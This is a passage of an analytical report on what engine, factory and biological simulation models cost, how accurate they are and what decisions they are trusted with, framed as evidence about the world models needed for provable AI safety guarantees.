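where Δ*y* is the change in the sensor readings, Δ*θ* is the change in the engine's condition, and *H* gives the effect of each kind of wear on each reading. Suppose a 1% loss of compressor efficiency raises the exhaust temperature by 5 degrees, and a 1% loss of turbine efficiency raises it by 10. If the exhaust is 10 degrees hotter than expected, the compressor may have lost 2%, the turbine may have lost 1%, or both may have lost something in between. The exhaust reading can't distinguish these cases.

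A second sensor can help. A worn compressor also makes the air leaving it hotter, so a thermometer there would show whether the compressor is the cause. But engines often have fewer useful sensors than ways to deteriorate, and the sensors drift too. Engineers therefore have to make assumptions about which kinds of wear are likely, which they can base on records from the rest of the fleet.

This is often good enough for maintenance. An airline wants to know whether an engine can stay on the wing for another few months, and a mistake often means an early removal or an unnecessary inspection. Engine makers generally don't publish what these models cost to build, since they sell monitoring as part of larger service contracts.

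A health model only detects damage that changes its sensor readings. A growing crack inside a turbine disc may leave the temperatures and pressures unchanged until the disc breaks. Airlines therefore replace turbine discs after a fixed number of flights, even if the health model shows an engine in excellent condition.

### Replacing a test with analysis

*Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* explains that when a company uses analysis instead of flight tests to show that an aircraft meets a requirement, its tools have to be accurate enough to give the same level of safety as the tests would. In practice, the company has to show the regulator how wrong its model might be.

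NASA sponsored Mauery (2021), *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis*. Alonso, a coauthor, told Aerospace America that for many of the conditions a plane must be certified for, a model's predictions are not accurate enough to replace flight tests and nobody knows their margin of error. Designers therefore can't tell how much safety margin to add.

In January 2021, the AIAA issued a recommended practice on using flight models to reduce flight testing (GlobalSpec, *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification*, 2021). *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025), from DLR, Boeing, Airbus and NASA, sets out a shared problem on which specialists can practise estimating uncertainty. But in June 2026, Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification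 By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) still described certification by analysis as a "long-pursued idea" that had yet to materialise.

Bird strikes are the best documented exception for engines. An engine has to withstand hitting a 4-kilogram bird during take-off or landing. Mudalige and colleagues report that a simulation has replaced the test for this, after ten years of work with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Analysis has also replaced a test that used strain gauges on an engine at altitude. Validation for such purposes often covers how engineers run the calculation, including the mesh and the model settings, so a company can't switch to a finer mesh or a newer material model and assume that the approval still applies.

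It took a company ten years to establish trust in a simulation of one brief event, even though it could fire birds at engines to check the results. Some of that time presumably went into developing the method and waiting for decisions, and engineers can reuse the result for later engines. But a world model for an AI system that controls an engine would have to cover many more events.

Regulations differ in how much analysis they allow. For a broken shaft, the manufacturer may show by either test or analysis that the failure won't have hazardous effects. If the shaft between a turbine and its compressor breaks, the turbine has nothing to drive, so it speeds up and its disc may burst. *Development and validation of a transient gas turbine simulation tool* notes that without an accurate way to predict the turbine's speed, designers make pessimistic assumptions and the disc ends up heavier. A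 coarse analysis can thus satisfy the regulator, but the aircraft has to carry the extra weight.

The US rule on broken blades, 14 CFR 33.94, is stricter. The company has to make the most critical fan or compressor blade fail at maximum speed, and do the same with the most critical turbine blade. Each time, the engine must contain the damage without catching fire or breaking its mounts, and keep running for 15 seconds unless the damage shuts it down. Analysis may replace only the test that leaves the rotor less unbalanced, and the company has to show that the analysis is equivalent to the test. On a large airliner engine, losing a fan blade generally unbalances the rotor more, so the company breaks one off in a real engine.

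The forces are large. Losing a blade of mass *m*, whose centre of mass is at radius *r*, from a fan turning at angular speed *ω* creates an unbalanced force of

*F* = *m r ω*².

When a fan spinning at 2,500 revolutions per minute loses a 10-kilogram blade centred 0.8 metres from the axis, the imbalance creates a force of about 550,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 55 tonnes, whose direction rotates with the fan. The blade hits the casing with as much energy as a one-tonne car at 75 kilometres per hour. Testing this on a real engine usually ruins it, so a test costs at least as much as the engine, plus the preparation and instruments. Engine makers rarely publish the full cost.

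The formula is exact, but it covers only the start of the event. The blade then breaks up, other blades hit the fragments, the fan grinds against its casing, and bolts and bearings may fail. Engineers can measure in a laboratory how each material breaks, but a model that gets every material right may still predict the wrong sequence, because small differences in the first few milliseconds can change which parts break next.

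This is why a physical baseline test is useful. If a company has already broken a blade off an earlier version of the engine, it can check whether the model reproduces the measured loads and damage. It can then use the model to predict the effect of a modest change. For instance, running the same fan 5% faster raises the unbalanced force by about 10%, and the engineers have to determine whether that would break something that survived the first test. For a completely new design, they would have to predict the whole sequence without a comparable test.

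At a simulation conference covered in Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE*, a speaker called Safarian insisted that tests will always be needed, but argued that engineers can learn "a lot more from a good validated analysis" than from a test. Both claims are plausible. A test shows one outcome under one set of conditions, while a validated model lets engineers vary the conditions and see what matters.

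### Contaminated metal in certified engines

In July 2023, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, disclosed a defect in engines that power many Airbus A320neo airliners. Pratt & Whitney makes some of the engines' compressor and turbine discs from powdered metal. Between late 2015 and 2021, some of the powder contained microscopic contaminants, which could cause discs to crack earlier than expected. Airlines had to remove hundreds of engines for inspection. In September 2023, RTX estimated that the defect would cost the companies that share the engine programme $6–7 billion in total and reduce its own operating profit by about $3 billion. It expected an average of 350 aircraft to be grounded between 2024 and 2026.

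This was a manufacturing defect, which a better model would not necessarily have caught. A stress calculation takes the strength of the metal as an input. If engineers enter the properties of clean metal, the program can calculate every stress correctly and still overestimate the life of a contaminated disc.

Engineers can treat contaminants as random. If a disc contains on average *λ* harmful particles, spread independently, the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−*λ*), which is nearly *λ* when *λ* is small. Contamination that raises *λ* from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 makes a flawed disc a hundred times more likely, even though the stresses are the same. The model can represent this, but engineers have to measure *λ*, and keep checking it, by inspecting powder and finished discs.

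A guarantee about an engine controller would depend on the factory in the same way. The proof might establish that the controller never lets a disc spin faster than is safe for one made to specification. As with the tank's ventilation, the operator could allow for defects by running the engine more gently, or rely on inspections to rule them out.

### The T-7A trainer

The US Air Force's T-7A training jet is a test of what digital methods can do for a whole aircraft. Boeing developed it with Saab and won the contract in 2018, and both Boeing and the Air Force promoted it as a showcase for digital design. Boeing credited these methods with an 80% reduction in assembly hours, which is believable because a precise geometric model lets workers fit parts together without reshaping them.

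It didn't prevent long delays. The Air Force had planned for the jet to be ready for use in 2024, but by 2023, when the Government Accountability Office examined the programme, the date had slipped to 2027. One major cause was the escape system, because tests with dummies on a rocket sled suggested that an ejection could injure pilots, who varied more in size than the pilots of earlier trainers. In flight tests, the aircraft also rocked from side to side when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air, so Boeing had to change the flight-control software.

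Rocking of this kind typically involves separated flow, which engine designers also find hard to simulate. Injuries during ejection depend on how human bodies respond to sudden forces, which drawings of the aircraft don't show. It isn't clear that more modelling would have avoided either problem, and ordinary management problems also contributed to the delay. But a digital design can evidently be accurate enough to build an aircraft from without being accurate enough to certify it.

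The table gives the same six items for aircraft engines as for power grids.

| Item | Aircraft engine models |
| --- | --- |
| What the model covers | Flow, heat and stress in single components or, with simplifications, most of an engine; wear in one engine in service; specific events such as a bird strike |
| Money and staff time | £14.7 million for ASiMoV and £17 million for its successor, mostly for simulation tools; ten years with the FAA for bird-strike simulations. Engine makers don't generally publish the cost of health models. |
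| Measurements needed | Component rigs with detailed flow data, full engine tests, destructive blade tests, and sensor readings from engines in service |
| Demonstrated error | Good agreement for compressors at the design point, worse elsewhere, with no reliable routine prediction of the stability limit. Mudalige and colleagues did not compare their 4.58-billion-point simulation with measurements. |
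| Upkeep | Continual refitting of health models as engines wear; renewed validation when designs or approved calculation methods change |
| Decisions the model is trusted to make | Choices between designs, timing of maintenance, and a few certification questions that regulators have agreed to settle by analysis |

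## What do digital twins of factories cost, and what are they trusted to decide?

A factory is usually easier to model than an aircraft engine, because most questions about it concern geometry, timing and control software rather than turbulence or fracture. A planner may want to know whether a new car body fits through the paint shop, or how many bodies will queue at a welding station. Companies use three main kinds of factory model and may call any of them a digital twin. A *layout and material-flow simulation* shows where equipment stands and how parts move through the factory. *Virtual commissioning* runs a machine's real control software against a simulated machine. A *live process twin* uses sensor data to track a running production line and suggest changes.

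### Queues and the people who work in them

A material-flow simulation typically reduces each machine to a processing time and each part to an item that waits, goes through the machine and moves on. It leaves out forces, temperatures and tool wear, unless somebody adds their effects as longer processing times or random breakdowns. Workers often appear as processing times too, so the model won't show that they hurry before a break or help at the next station when it falls behind.

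These omissions can matter a lot on a busy line. Suppose a car body reaches a station every 60 seconds on average, and the station needs *s* seconds on average. The station is then busy for a fraction *ρ* = *s*/60 of the time. If both times vary randomly in the way that textbook queueing models assume (exponential distributions), the average wait is

*ρs* / (1 − *ρ*).

With *s* = 54, bodies wait about 8 minutes. If the workers really take 57 seconds, the wait is 18 minutes, so a 3-second error in the input more than doubles the wait. An automated planner built to maximize the line's output would load the station even more heavily, which would increase the effect of small errors.

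Rough factory models take little time to build. *Rapid Modeling Architecture for Lightweight Simulator to Accelerate and Improve Decision Making* (2025) compares the time needed to model a rail car factory with a commercial simulator and with the researchers' own prototype. The researchers capped modelling at 20 hours because they thought more would be impractical early in a decision. The prototype cut modelling time by 78.3%, to at most about 4.3 hours. The test covered only one factory and the researchers' own tool, but the 20-hour limit gives some idea of how little staff time people will spend on a model that only helps them compare early designs.

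### Testing control software on a simulated machine

During commissioning, engineers switch on a new machine and get it to work, and they often have to finish the control software on site. In virtual commissioning, they connect the controller to a simulated machine beforehand. When the program sends a command to extend a cylinder, the simulation moves a virtual cylinder and then sends the signal that the real end switch would send.

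The simulation has to get the signals and their order right, but it can omit most of the physics. For example, a simulated gripper may hold every part it closes on, while a real one drops some of the oily ones. FH Technikum Wien's *Virtual Commissioning* points out that a simple model can test whether a sequence of steps is correct, but not how well the plant performs or how it behaves in a malfunction. People are also more likely to get hurt during a malfunction.

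Companies can't measure the benefit of virtual commissioning in ordinary projects, because they never carry out the same project both with and without it. Zäh, Wünsch and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* ("Benefits of virtual commissioning", 2006) and in more detail in Wünsch's *Methoden für die virtuelle Inbetriebnahme automatisierter Produktionssysteme* (2008). Sixty developers wrote control software for the same can press, which had 10 actuators and 17 sensors, and then commissioned the press. Half could test their software on a simulated press before commissioning.

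| Result | Without simulation | With simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements the software met when real commissioning began | 37% | 84% |
| Time for real commissioning | 100% | 25% |
| Total time | 100% | 85% |

This is fairly good evidence that simulation helps developers find errors earlier, though the evaluation wasn't fully independent. The researchers weren't vendors, but they belonged to the institute at the Technical University of Munich that was developing the method.

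They also gave the developers a finished model and didn't count the work of building it. The sessions lasted 2.5 hours on average, so a 15% saving comes to about 24 minutes per developer. A company that built the model for a single developer and a single press would have saved working time only if the model took less than 24 minutes to build. Virtual commissioning can still save money on a large plant, because an hour on a customer's site with the line idle costs much more than an hour in the office.

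According to Wünsch, building the model is the most laborious part of virtual commissioning. He assumes, as a first approximation, that this effort grows in proportion to the number of signals between controller and machine. The number of situations to test grows much faster. The can press's 17 on/off sensors have 131,072 possible combinations, and each additional sensor doubles that number. Developers test a small fraction of them. A verifier would have to cover every combination that can occur, which is feasible for a can press but much harder for a car plant.

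According to *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), virtual commissioning has not become an industry standard because it takes a lot of modelling and would require automation engineers to know simulation well. Real commissioning still follows, first at the company that assembles the system and then at the customer, according to a University of Stuttgart project page. Wünsch expects engineers to check all necessary functions and safety mechanisms on the real machine, even if they have fixed every known error in simulation.

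### Twins of a running line

*Man, machine and work in a digital twin setup* (2020) describes how a model can stay in use after commissioning. Data from the line keeps it up to date, and software can assess the situation automatically. The twin can help reschedule orders or reassign workers when demand changes, but a person sees and approves each proposed solution before it goes ahead. BMW's Regensburg plant has a real-time twin that can simulate production and scheduling down to the individual work order, according to NYU DRI's *Digital Twins*.

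Like an engine's health model, a live twin misses whatever its sensors don't measure, such as a paint oven door that an operator props open on hot days. The person who reviews the twin's proposals may know about the door, but an AI system that acted on them directly would need that information in its world model.

### NIST's cost figures

*Economics of Digital Twins* (Thomas, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most careful public source on costs. Thomas lists five: developing the model, installing sensors and other data tracking, analysing the data, maintaining the data tracking, and maintaining the model. He expects total cost to rise faster and faster as a company demands more accuracy, detail and more factors it can vary, while the benefits level off. Simple data tracking is therefore the better purchase for many factories.

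A safety guarantee changes this calculation. Thomas distinguishes benefits that grow with every improvement in precision from benefits that depend on a threshold. For example, a bolt has to fit its nut, and extra precision after that gains little. A safety proof also has a threshold, because a better model adds nothing to the guarantee until the verifier can complete the proof. The most profitable precision for a factory may be well short of that point.

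The prices that Thomas collected cover very different things.

| What the money buys | Cost | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twin software for one user | $600–800 | Market research firm |
| A twin application or platform | $20,000–90,000, depending on company size | IT consulting firm |
| Software and hardware for a twin of a 600,000-square-foot office building | $1–2 million | Market research firm |
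| A twin of a 300,000-square-foot high-tech factory or laboratory building | $510,000–720,000 | Case study based on public data |
| A company's annual spending on digital twins | $1 million or more at 86% of companies | Survey of 300 US executives by PTC, a software vendor |

The cost figure for a factory covers a digital twin of the building, and the twin's benefits come mainly from operations and maintenance. Thomas cautions that it is unclear how such figures apply to manufacturing processes. Software accounts for 30% of the cost of the office building's twin, and hardware accounts for the remaining $700,000 to $1.4 million.

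The factory building also has the slowest payback of the seven building types in the case study, at nine years, compared with four for a hospital. If the savings arrive evenly and the owner discounts them at 7% a year, the payback takes almost 15 years.

Evidence on returns is weaker still. Thomas cites a car plant that reportedly cut the time to make a car from 14–17 hours to 9–10 and raised profits by 41–54%. He calculates that an improvement of this size across the industry would raise profits by only 19–25%. Even that may be too high. His calculation seems to treat 41–54% as the reduction in production time, but the reported hours give a reduction closer to 40%, which at the same rate would raise profits by about 19%.

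Thomas estimates that digital twins could bring US manufacturing $37.9 billion a year in benefits. A simulation that varied his assumptions, mostly downwards, gave a 90% range of $16.1–38.6 billion. His estimate assumes that digital twins are the most expensive 15% of investments in data tracking and analysis. He supports the 15% figure partly by analogy, for example with the share of American adults who hold advanced degrees. He acknowledges a wide range of error and concludes only that the benefits are probably in the low tens of billions.

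### BMW's virtual factory

BMW Group (2025) announced in June that its production planners were using digital twins of over 30 sites. These combine data on buildings, equipment, logistics and vehicles with 3D simulations of manual work. BMW planned to bring more than 40 new or updated vehicles into production by 2027, testing each launch virtually first.

The clearest example in *BMW Group scales Virtual Factory*, a company press release by Schmerbeck, is checking that a new vehicle doesn't hit anything on its way through the production line. Staff used to guide a real body through by hand, often over several weekends, and sometimes had to empty and clean the dip tanks in the paint shop. BMW says a simulation now takes three days, while real testing took almost four weeks. It also projects that the virtual factory will reduce production planning costs by up to 30%. These are BMW's own figures,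 and it didn't announce what the twins cost to build.

The collision check suits simulation well because it concerns solid objects that BMW can scan. It is also easy to make conservative. If the scanned positions are wrong by at most 1 centimetre and the body sways by at most 3, a simulated gap of more than 4 centimetres rules out a collision. This is a sound overapproximation that needs no model of why the body sways, but it stops being sound if someone installs a new bracket after the scan.

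Thomas counts planning models as digital twins even if they have no live link to a plant, because companies commonly do. The National Academies' definition excludes models without that link.

### Machines that can stop

Factories have advantages over most other places where an AI system might act. People built them and can measure them, walls and fences keep out weather and strangers, and machines repeat the same operation many times. A station that handles one part a minute completes 3,000 cycles in about two days, which is enough to support a claim that its failure probability is below one in a thousand, if the cycles are independent and representative. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take almost six years.

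The most important advantage of factories is that operators can usually stop a machine if something goes wrong. A grid operator can't stop the grid without causing the blackout that the safety specification forbids. Some factory equipment can't simply be shut off either, such as a crane holding a load or a bioreactor keeping drug-producing cells alive.

Factories can protect people without an accurate model of production because stopping the machines is usually safe. A separate safety controller, certified to standards such as IEC 61508, monitors emergency stops, door switches and light curtains, which detect anyone who crosses a row of light beams. If one of these is triggered, the controller stops the dangerous movement, whatever the production software is doing.

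Engineers place a light curtain far enough away that the machine stops before a person can reach it. The international standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

*S* = *KT* + *C*

where *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* is the total time needed to stop and *C* allows for how far someone can reach before the beams detect them. For a walking person, the standard uses a *K* of 1.6 metres per second. If the machine stops within 0.3 seconds, the curtain has to be at least 0.48 metres away, plus *C*.

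This formula amounts to a very small world model. It assumes only that people won't approach faster than *K*, without predicting where they will go or what the machine is making. Engineers can measure the stopping time directly, and again as the brakes wear. The assumption about people can still be false, since a running person moves faster than 1.6 metres per second.

Most factory twins have no safety proof because other equipment handles safety. If a twin's forecast is wrong, orders are late or a planner buys the wrong conveyor. These mistakes can be expensive, but they rarely justify the testing that a proof would need.

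### Using factory prices as a reference point

The cost of a factory twin is therefore mostly the cost of getting useful advice in a setting that is unusually easy to model. A guarantee that an AI system running a production line won't injure anyone with moving machinery might not need a twin. It could rely on the safety controller and measured stopping times, provided that the AI system can't reprogram the controller or leave a load hanging over a walkway when the power goes off.

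A guarantee that no car leaves the plant with defective brakes is much more demanding. The world model would have to cover materials, wear, inspection errors and what workers do when they are in a hurry. The prices Thomas collected don't include the tests needed to bound all of these. They are more useful as a rough minimum for describing a site and keeping data about it flowing. Even that minimum may be too low for the supply chains whose modelling ARIA has funded, because a manufacturer can't scan or stop its suppliers' factories as it can its own.

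| Item | Factory models |
| --- | --- |
| What the model covers | Layout, collisions and queues; the signals between a controller and its machine; the current state of a running line |
| Money and staff time | Under 20 hours for a rough material-flow model; $510,000–720,000 for a twin of a factory building; $1 million or more a year at most companies in a vendor's survey. BMW didn't announce its costs. |
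| Measurements needed | 3D scans, processing times, lists of control signals and live sensor data; stopping times for safety equipment |
| Demonstrated error | Rarely public. In the can press experiment, software that developers had tested on a model still missed 16% of requirements when real commissioning began. |
| Upkeep | Maintenance of sensors, data and model, with new scans when the layout changes. Public cost figures are scarce. |
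| Decisions the model is trusted to make | Layout, planning and early corrections to control software; proposals for scheduling that a person approves. Separate safety controllers protect people. |

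## How well can biological processes be simulated, and at what cost?

Biologists can now simulate the full life of one very simple bacterium, but the simulation leaves out some molecular interactions, and each run takes several days on two graphics processors. Biologists have no complete plan of a cell to work from, unlike a car maker, which can scan its factory, or an engine maker, which has drawings of every part. They also still don't know what many genes do. Models of living things are easier to trust when the question is narrow, such as how far a dose of insulin will lower one patient's blood sugar.

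### The first model of a whole cell

The bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has one of the smallest known genomes, with only 525 genes. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi et al., 2012) describes a simulation of its whole life cycle, including every gene whose function biologists had identified.

They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and breaking down nutrients, and modelled each with whatever mathematics suited it. For metabolism they used an optimisation method that calculates the flow through each chemical reaction, and they treated protein breakdown as random. The 28 models share 16 variables that together describe the cell's state, including how many copies it has of each molecule. For each simulated second, every model starts from the shared variables and calculates its own changes, and the program then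 updates the variables for the next second. This works only if the processes barely affect each other within a second, which the researchers assumed.

The model has more than 1,900 measured parameters, and the researchers drew on over 900 publications and databases. Some measurements contradicted each other. For example, the published DNA content of a cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of the chromosome. *M. genitalium* is also hard to study in the laboratory, so much of the data came from other species. The review *Multi-scale models of whole cells* describes the work as very labour-intensive and says the program runs to nearly 3,000 pages of code. Karr and colleagues list the grants and fellowships that funded the work but don't give a total cost.

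They compared the model with several kinds of measurement.

| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Concentrations of small molecules | Within a factor of ten of values from *E. coli*, a different bacterium, for every molecule in one data set and 70% of those in a newer one |
| Whether the cell survives without a given gene | 79% correct |
| Growth rates of 12 strains, each with one gene disabled | Two-thirds consistent with experiment |
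| Energy use | The modelled processes account for about 44% of the energy that growing cells produce |

The 79% is only modestly better than guessing that every gene is essential. Another review, *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, counts 382 essential genes out of the 525, so that guess would be right about 73% of the time. (The comparison is rough, because the model made predictions for about 400 genes.) Karr and colleagues calculate that chance alone would almost never produce their result, so the model does contain information about which genes matter, but not enough for anyone to rely on a single prediction.

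The individual errors matter more for a safety guarantee. The model predicted that the bacterium could not live without the gene *lpdA*, but an earlier experiment had found that it could. When Karr and colleagues grew a strain without the gene, their first method detected no growth, but a second showed slow growth. They suspect that another enzyme does the missing enzyme's job badly, using only about 5% of its maximum capacity. The model did not include this reaction. If someone had disabled *lpdA* to stop escaped bacteria from multiplying, the model would have supported a false guarantee that this would work.

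In two other strains, the researchers traced the error to reaction rates. Where sources disagreed, they had deliberately chosen the least restrictive rate, and for these two reactions it came from distantly related species. Lower rates, closer to those measured in near relatives, brought the predictions into line with the experiments. The original rates had led the researchers to overestimate how fast the bacteria could grow, which would be harmless in a proof that growth stays below some limit. Engineers can easily allow for faster reactions by raising the rates, but to allow for the *lpdA* reaction, they would have had to suspect that it existed.

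Combining separate bounds on each process could also make a sound model very loose. In the simulations, the time a cell took to begin copying its DNA varied by 64% from cell to cell and the time it took to finish varied by 38%, but the length of the whole life cycle varied by only 9%. Cells that started late had built up a larger stock of DNA's building blocks, so they copied faster. An engineer who bounded each stage separately and added up the worst cases would allow for cells that are slow at both stages, which hardly ever occur if Karr and colleagues are right about this mechanism.

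### More genes and many more parameters

Karr and colleagues called their model a "first draft" and wanted to repeat the work on *E. coli*, which is much easier to study. Macklin and colleagues published an *E. coli* model in 2020. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, it includes 1,214 genes, roughly a quarter of the bacterium's total, and over 19,000 parameters. Its builders reviewed 12,000 papers and used 1,200.

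That is about 16 parameters per gene, compared with fewer than 4 for *M. genitalium*. Added detail therefore increased the work more than added genes did. If checking each of the 12,000 papers took 15 minutes and extracting data from each of the 1,200 took 4 hours, the reading would take 7,800 hours, or more than four years for one person working full-time. The times per paper are guesses, but the total excludes all programming and new experiments.

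Researchers also need to know how much the uncertain parameters affect the simulation's results. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that one simulation with a modified version of the *M. genitalium* model takes about a day on one processor core. Testing a higher and a lower value for each of 1,900 parameters, with ten runs per value because the simulation is partly random, would take 38,000 core-days, or about ten months on the 128-core cluster that Karr and colleagues used.

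This analysis would change only one parameter at a time. Running all four combinations of higher and lower values for each of the 1.8 million pairs of parameters, ten times each, would take about 1,500 years on that cluster. Faster computers and surrogate models can greatly reduce this time, but varying the parameters of known reactions can't reveal a missing one, like the reaction the model lacked for *lpdA*.

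### A minimal cell in three dimensions

Other researchers have made the problem smaller by simplifying the cell. The J. Craig Venter Institute built JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with 493 genes, by removing genes that its natural parent did not need in the laboratory. But the function of about a fifth of its protein-coding genes is still unclear.

*Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways in which a group at the University of Illinois simulated this cell. The version that needs less computation covers a complete cell cycle and ignores the positions of molecules, as if the cell were constantly stirred. Of 207 simulated cells, 33 ran out of a molecule needed to process sugar, and the researchers present results for the 174 that stayed healthy. Excluding the failed cells is reasonable for studying how a healthy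 cell works, but a safety analyst would have to find out whether one real cell in six fails like this or whether the model is wrong.

The version that needs more computation tracks molecules as they move and meet, with over 7,200 possible reactions. One graphics processing unit (GPU) took 8 to 10 hours to simulate the first 20 minutes of a cell's life, and the researchers simulated only 8 cells this way. The simulation started from a real cell's dimensions, measured by electron microscopy. Many other inputs came from different species. For example, the researchers estimated the starting concentrations of small molecules mainly from *E. coli*.

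*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) extended the three-dimensional simulation to the whole cell cycle, including growth and division. The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that 50 simulations took 15,000 GPU-hours. Each simulation needed two GPUs for four to six days to cover 105 minutes of the cell's life, so it ran 55 to 82 times slower than the real cell.

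At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, all 50 simulations would cost about $30,000. The people and laboratories behind them cost far more. The US National Science Foundation gave $30 million to the centre that did this work, according to Kurtzweil (2023). The grant also covers imaging, studies of diseased cells and a partnership with the game Minecraft, among other things, so only part of it could have gone to this simulation. The figure also leaves out earlier work. The group had been publishing models of parts of the cell since 2018, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

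The length of the simulated cell cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one, an error of about 2%. That is remarkable for a model with so many parts, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because experiments both guided and tested the simulations, according to the news bureau. Imaging data also constrained the cell's growth, according to the paper's abstract.

Some of the timing also follows from simple arithmetic. In *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, a follow-up study, the average simulated cell starts copying its DNA after 5 minutes and finishes after 50. The chromosome has 543,000 base pairs, and two sets of copying machinery start at the same place and go in opposite directions. At 100 base pairs per second, a speed measured in a related bacterium, copying takes

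543,000 / (2 × 100) = 2,715 seconds,

or about 45 minutes. The full simulation calculates the copying speed from the supply of building blocks, so the agreement isn't automatic. Still, a rough calculation with one borrowed number gives the same duration. The average length of a stage is therefore not a very demanding test of thousands of other reactions.

A model's starting arrangement can also produce the result that the model seems to predict. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A's expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* discusses two other physical models of the minimal cell, in which DNA spreads through the whole interior as it does in reality. Their builders placed the ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) where microscopes showed them, then fitted the DNA into the remaining space. They left out most proteins, so the DNA had to spread through the whole interior.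 The match with reality is therefore not evidence that the models have the right forces between molecules.

### Virtual cells that learn from data

With machine learning, researchers may not need to list every reaction. They switch genes on or off in many cells, measure how active the other genes become, and train a neural network to predict the results of changes that weren't in its training data. Many people call these networks "virtual cells", although the networks generally predict gene activity and leave out the cell's growth, shape and division.

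In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models of this kind with deliberately simple methods. One predicts the effect of changing two genes by adding up the effects of changing each one alone. If switching on gene A raises the activity of gene C by 2 units, and switching on gene B lowers it by 1, the method predicts that switching on both will raise it by 1. This method can't represent interactions between A and B, but none of the seven models did better. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in the same year that its State model beat simple baselines after training on data that included over 100 million experimentally altered cells.

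Better average predictions would help drug researchers choose which experiments to run, but a verifier would also need a bound on the error, including for combinations of genes that nobody has tested. Average accuracy is a poor guide to that bound. Most pairs of genes may hardly interact, so the simple additive method, which ignores interactions, can score well and still be wrong about the few pairs that are dangerous.

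### Blood sugar and bioreactors

An automated insulin pump needs a much smaller model. The pump's software calculates how much insulin to deliver from glucose sensor readings. Too much insulin can make a patient unconscious or kill them, so the specification has to include a lower limit on blood glucose.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 10 millimoles per litre and must not fall below 4. Past measurements show that one unit of insulin lowers it by between 1.5 and 3. In the worst case, a dose of *d* units brings it down to 10 − 3*d*, so the largest safe dose is 2 units. If the patient is less sensitive that day, 2 units bring the level down only to 7, and the pump has to correct it later. (This leaves out meals and insulin from earlier doses, which real software has to consider.)

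The calculation needs only the range of how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose, not a model of genes or organs. Doctors can measure that range, and a sensor shows the result of a dose within hours. But the range has to include unusual days. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and if one unit lowers glucose by 4 after a long run, the supposedly safe dose lowers the patient's glucose to 2.

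Diabetes simulators let developers test insulin pump software on virtual patients before real ones. Developers can vary quantities such as insulin sensitivity between virtual patients to match the variation between real people, then test the same software on hundreds of patients who eat late or miscount the carbohydrates in a meal. The simulator is useful for this purpose as long as it predicts glucose levels accurately, even if it is wrong about almost everything else in the body. It would be of little use for testing whether a new drug damages the liver.

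The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made this link between model and purpose explicit in its 2023 guidance on computer models in medical device submissions. Under this guidance, the evidence a company should provide depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how badly patients could be hurt if the decision is wrong. Oberkampf and colleagues left such judgments out of their maturity scale, but a regulator has to make them because it must approve or refuse the device.

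Measurements can also keep a simple model accurate for a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow and produce something useful, such as a drug. Suppose the cells double once a day and the model's growth rate is 5% too low. After ten days without a measurement, the tank contains 2^0.5 times as many cells as predicted, or 41% more. If staff count the cells every day and correct the model, the error never exceeds about 4%.

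Frequent correction doesn't help with something the model leaves out. If one bacterium gets into a bioreactor for every million drug-producing cells, and the bacteria double every hour, they will outnumber those cells in less than a day. A model of the drug-producing cells would not predict this, even if it had been accurate for years. As with the heated tank, the operator may do better to seal the bioreactor and test for contamination than to model the effects of every possible contaminant.

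### Can a model show that a genetic sequence is harmless?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to formally prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, partly because scientists don't know what much of the genetic material already in the human body does.

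Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that predicting how a new virus will affect people would require a molecular simulation of an entire human body. In the Illinois work, simulating one cycle of a minimal bacterial cell took about 300 GPU-hours. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, most of them far larger and more complicated. Even if each human cell took no more computing than the bacterium, a million GPUs would need over a million years to simulate less than two hours of the body's activity, so if Dickson is right about what the proof requires, producing one this way is infeasible.

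Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* disputes the requirement. She agrees that scientists would need an impossible amount of data and computing to predict how often an infected person will cough. But she argues that they could guarantee a virus won't infect people at all just by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. They could check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, modeling a tiny patch of cell membrane for each pair. Anything that might get in would fail the check. This would also block some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells, and Ammann accepts that as a consequence of using a conservative model.

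Her answer to Dickson's argument about the size of the simulation holds up. A sound model of entry doesn't have to predict the course of a disease, just as a light curtain in a factory doesn't have to predict where people walk. But the model is sound only if several assumptions about biology hold, and those are harder to defend than the light curtain's assumption about how fast people walk.

A genetic sequence can cause harm without enabling entry into human cells, for example by encoding a toxin or something that attacks crops or livestock. So even if the check were completely reliable about human infection, it would not show that a sequence is harmless. Advocates could add further checks, but each would need its own model and evidence.

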